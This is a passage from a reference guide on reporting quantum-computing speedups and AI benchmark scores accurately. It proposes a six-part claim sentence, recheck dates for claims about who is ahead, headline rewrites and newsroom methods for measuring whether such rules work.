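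NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that benchmark reports may rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different kinds of performance or misjudge uncertainty. For example, testing a model on 500 questions gives its exact score on those questions but only an estimate of its score on all questions of that type. In July NIST also released draft templates for the documents that developers publish about their AI systems. Reporters are more likely to read those documents than a technical evaluation.

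NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the most detailed advice for outside evaluators. NAAIMES is a network set up by nine countries and the European Union to improve AI testing. The paper advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, and to state what they have left out. If a program grades the answers, they should compare its marks with human marks on a representative sample. They should also record each prompt change they make to try to improve a score, and its effect, much as McGeoch wants researchers to report tuning. A baseline, such as human performance, helps readers tell whether a score of 10% is good or bad.

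NAAIMES also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have external validity, meaning that results carry over from the test to real conditions. But the NAAIMES guide doesn't cover how to interpret results. An evaluator could follow every step in the guide when testing a model on graduate-level science questions, and a newspaper could still report the result as showing that AI is smarter than scientists.

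### A sentence that holds all six parts

A researcher can fit a complete result into one sentence by filling in this form:

> In [date], [system] [result and measure] on [problem class], compared with [baseline], using [settings].

The parts of the claim can come in a different order. For Google's 2015 test, the sentence might read: "In December 2015, Google reported that, counting only annealing time, a D-Wave 2X annealer doing 20-microsecond runs was about 180 million times faster than simulated annealing on one processor core at 945-variable problems designed to be hard for simulated annealing."

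At 39 words, this suits an abstract better than the opening of a news story. A reporter could write, "The machine was 180 million times faster than one standard program, on a problem that Google had designed to defeat it." The settings and the date can go in the next sentence, but the problem class and the baseline should stay in the same sentence as the number, so that anyone who copies the sentence copies them too. Live Science, Amherst College and USC all gave important limits, but they put them further down, so a reader who copied only the opening would omit them.

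The British trial with press offices gives this rule some indirect support. News items matched a release's cautious main claim far more often than they repeated its statement about cause and effect, which could be in a separate sentence. The comparison is rough because many news items had a cautious main claim even when the release didn't.

This table separates the existing rules from those that this reference proposes:

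| Rule | Origin |
|---|---|
| Put important qualifications in the abstract, next to the claim | Bailey |
| Give run times, and report tuning time with tuned results | McGeoch |
| Publish the methods and data that a rival would need | Lanes and colleagues; Ye and colleagues |
| Publish the target before the experiment | Kapit and colleagues |
| Define what a benchmark measures and what it leaves out | NAAIMES |
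| Label an estimated time and name the method behind it | Proposed here, as a looser version of Bailey's ban on estimates |
| Keep the problem class and baseline in the same sentence as the number | Proposed here |
| Give a date for rechecking and a person to contact about corrections | Proposed here |

### Who should do what

| Person | Duties | What they can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Write the full sentence, put it in the abstract and publish the data behind it | None of the six parts |
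| Press officer | Put the full sentence near the top of the release, and ask which setting produced each figure | Technical details that the paper covers |
| Reporter | Keep the problem class and baseline with the number, and call someone who works on the rival method | Settings that wouldn't change a reader's conclusion |
| Headline writer | Name the task and the rival, or leave out the number | Settings, and the date if it appears just below |
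| Policy analyst | Cite the paper, record the date of the last check, and write down the weakest claim that the policy needs | Parts of the result that the decision doesn't depend on |

The researcher has the most to do because everyone else can pass on only the limits they are given. But the researcher may not be the best person to spot a missing baseline. For an annealing result, a reporter would learn more from someone who writes optimisation software for ordinary computers than from a second quantum physicist. The reporter could usefully ask that person what they would have run against the annealer.

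Press officers should be especially careful with figures that come from different settings, like those in Microsoft's post about its medical AI. Giving each figure its own full sentence makes any mismatch easy to see.

Reporters often don't write their own headlines, so a headline can leave out limits that the article states. A newsroom can reduce this risk by having the reporter give the headline writer one sentence to work from, with the size of the speedup, the task and what the speedup was measured against. Policy analysts have a similar problem when a colleague shortens their briefing into a slide, so the slide should start from the same kind of sentence.

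### When to check again, and how to correct

A claim about who is ahead can go out of date quickly. Rose's 2013 claim about the newer D-Wave chip lasted no more than three weeks, and Mauron and Carleo answered D-Wave's magnet experiment the same month *Science* published it.

For AI scores, past progress gives a rough idea of how long a figure will last. If a record doubles every d months, then after t months it will be 2^(t/d) times as high. METR's longest time horizon doubled about every 4.7 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. At that rate, the record will be 25% above a published figure after

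4.7 × log₂(1.25) ≈ 1.5 months.

Records really rise in jumps, when companies release new models, so a writer should also check after each major release.

This reference proposes a recheck date no more than three months ahead for any claim about the best machine, program or model. After that date, nobody should repeat the claim in the present tense without looking for newer results. Three months is a judgement, and a longer period could suit a slower field. Mathematical proofs don't need a recheck date, and neither do past-tense statements such as "Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index in October 2025", because later results can't make them false.

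Writers should treat a mistake differently from a result that newer work has overtaken. METR found an error in its curve-fitting that had made its earlier time horizons too high from the start. An error like that calls for a correction at the top of the page, giving the old and new figures, and a message to any outlet known to have used the old one. The claim that "no known program can simulate the largest diamond lattices" may have been accurate in 2024 and become outdated later. It needs only a dated note underneath, with the original wording left visible so that readers can see what changed.

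Correcting a claim should be routine. McGeoch writes that the leading commercial participants in a respected software benchmark withdrew in 2018, after one company was accused of cherry-picking benchmark results for a marketing brochure. As a result, the public lost a source of fair comparisons.

### Four headlines, rewritten

| Original | Rewrite | Length in words | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
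| "Google quantum computer is now 100m times faster than yours" (Silicon Republic, 2015) | Quantum computer 100m times faster than one program on puzzle designed to stump it | 10 → 14 | The baseline, and the fact that the puzzle favoured the machine | Google's name and the joke about the reader's computer |
| "D-Wave's Quantum Supremacy Result Stands" (D-Wave, 2026) | Rival programs have matched only part of our 2025 magnet experiment | 5 → 11 | The task, and an admission that rivals had made progress | A short, confident verdict |
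| A headline with the verb "overturns" (Simons Foundation, 2026) | Ordinary computer matches D-Wave machine on some simulated magnets | 9 in the rewrite | The task, and a sign that the match is partial | The drama of a defeat |
| "AI Agents Are Terrible Freelance Workers" (WIRED, 2025) | Best AI agent matches freelancers on six of 240 jobs | 6 → 10 | The score, the baseline and the size of the test | An overall judgement of the agents |

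Three of the rewrites can be compared with a full original, and they are four to six words longer. Each leaves something out. The first sentence of the Google story would still have to mention that other programs could beat the machine. "Some simulated magnets" is vague, but most readers wouldn't understand "diamond lattices with graded links."

The same-sentence rule wouldn't have applied to "stands" or "overturns", because neither contains a number. The rule should also cover words that declare a winner or a limit, such as "beats", "supremacy" and "can't". A writer who uses one should name the task next to it.

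Someone who finds WIRED's headline in December 2026 will get the wrong idea about current agents. The rewrite is less likely to mislead them, because "six of 240 jobs" sounds like the result of one test, and they can compare it with a newer score.

### Will people just remove the limits?

In a January note from METR (2026) on common misreadings of time horizons, Thomas Kwa expects people to strip out the caveats whatever authors do. The 2013 case supports him, because McGeoch and Wang put the rival program and the problem size next to their figure and others still left them out. The finding that four out of five news items omitted a press release's statement about cause and effect also supports him.

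What authors do can still affect whether caveats survive, though. News stories contained caveats much more often when the press releases did. Some journalists also restore caveats that others have dropped. Derek Thompson, for example, spoke to METR employees, read their explanations and wrote an article about the main misunderstandings of the time-horizon chart. He quotes Sydney Von Arx of METR, who had told MIT Technology Review that "people are reading too much into the graph". But the chart is free to see and share, while Thompson's full analysis was only for paid subscribers.

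Kwa's objection is a good reason to put the limits in the phrase that people will quote. "A five-hour time horizon" leaves out the success rate and the kind of work. "Passes half of software tasks that take people five hours" includes both, and removing them would require rewriting the phrase. METR could put similar words on the axis of its chart, which would help meet Bailey's standard for graphs that people see on their own. No reporting rule can stop a determined promoter from deleting them.

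### Space and attention

If a phone alert doesn't have room for 14 words, the writer can leave out the number. "Google tests quantum computer on made-to-order puzzle" is seven words and doesn't exaggerate. Lack of space is a weaker excuse in an article, since Science News covered the problem class, the baseline and the faster programs in a few sentences in 2015.

Readers may also lose interest when a claim comes with conditions. The health-news studies found no sign that caveats reduced coverage, but journalists decide what gets covered, and the studies didn't measure whether readers clicked or kept reading. A news site could test this by showing some readers a headline with the conditions and others the same headline without them.

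There is better evidence about which kind of caution to use. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues found that hedging reduced credibility but using the past tense didn't. So "beat one program in a 2015 test" should work better than "might be faster", and it also tells readers more.

### Caveats that protect the writer

The same-sentence rule makes it harder for a company to put a bold claim at the top of a post and a caveat at the bottom, then point to the caveat when someone complains. Google's 2015 blog post had roughly this structure, whatever its author intended.

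Vague caveats are a bigger problem, because a rule that requires limits may encourage people to add empty ones. "Results may vary" and "in the evaluated settings" could go into almost any paper. An editor should cut a caveat if it names nothing a reader could look up and the reader would act the same without it. "The doctors could not look anything up" easily passes this test. Some writers will still fill in the six-part sentence with words that sound precise and mean little, so an editor has to read each part as well as check that it is there.

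### Caution that hides progress

A list of limits can make a large advance look small. Claude Fable 5.2, at a high-effort setting, fails more than half of the tasks in the Remote Labor Index, and those tasks don't represent all freelance work. A reader who learns only these limits may conclude that little has changed, when the best score 13 months earlier was 2.5%.

The remedy is to add the previous comparable result, such as "up from 2.5% in October 2025", to show how fast the score is rising. If the test or the settings changed in between, the writer should mention that too. Sceptical claims need the same six parts as enthusiastic ones, so instead of writing "AI can't do this job", the writer should state which systems failed, at which tasks and when.

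Writers also shouldn't narrow a claim that has broad support, for example by adding "in this study" to a proven general result. Editors should send back claims that are too narrow as well as those that are too broad.

This objection is reasonable in an emergency. The first warning of a security problem often lacks most of the six parts, so an official who waits for a complete sentence may act too late. The official can instead act on the weaker claim and mark the missing parts as unknown.

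### How to measure whether the rules work

A newsroom could start by collecting its past stories about speedups and AI scores. Two people would independently mark whether each story's headline and first two sentences included the problem class and the baseline, and whether its main claim was wider than the paper's, narrower or about right. Counting the narrower ones would show whether the rules were making writers too timid.

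Ye and colleagues offer a model for this work. They fixed the design of each comparison before calculating any outcome, had a second person recode the items, and had a third check a sample of 120. They measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two coders agreed 92% of the time on whether they could plan a check, with a κ of 0.84. They agreed 97% of the time on whether a claim had a design they could audit, but κ was only 0.78. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 52% agreement on the first decision and 84% on the second. If nearly every story in a newsroom omits the baseline, coders checking for it would also agree often by chance, so the newsroom should report κ along with the percentage.

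To find out whether the rules cause an improvement, the newsroom could assign new stories at random to editing with or without them. Suppose 40% of stories now include both parts and the editors hope to reach 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level, the number of stories needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.2² ≈ 95.

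Detecting an increase from 40% to 50% would require about 385 stories in each group. Few newsrooms publish that many stories about speedups in a year, so several would have to pool their results. Editors who learn the rules may also start applying them to the comparison stories, which would hide part of the effect. Assigning whole desks or newsrooms instead of single stories would reduce that problem, but it would take more stories.

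Including a baseline in a story doesn't show that anyone understood it. The newsroom could show readers one version of the opening and ask whether the machine would also be faster at planning a delivery route. For Google's 2015 test, the right answer is that they can't tell from the result. To test Kwa's prediction directly, the newsroom could check a month later how many other outlets had kept the problem class and the baseline when they repeated the story.

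A government agency would need a different measure, because a briefing may have only a few readers. It could take 50 claims from past briefings, have analysts recheck them on their due dates, and record how many had changed and how many of those changes affected a recommendation. If many claims changed before their due dates, the agency should check more often. If almost none did, it could wait six months between checks and use the time for claims that matter more.
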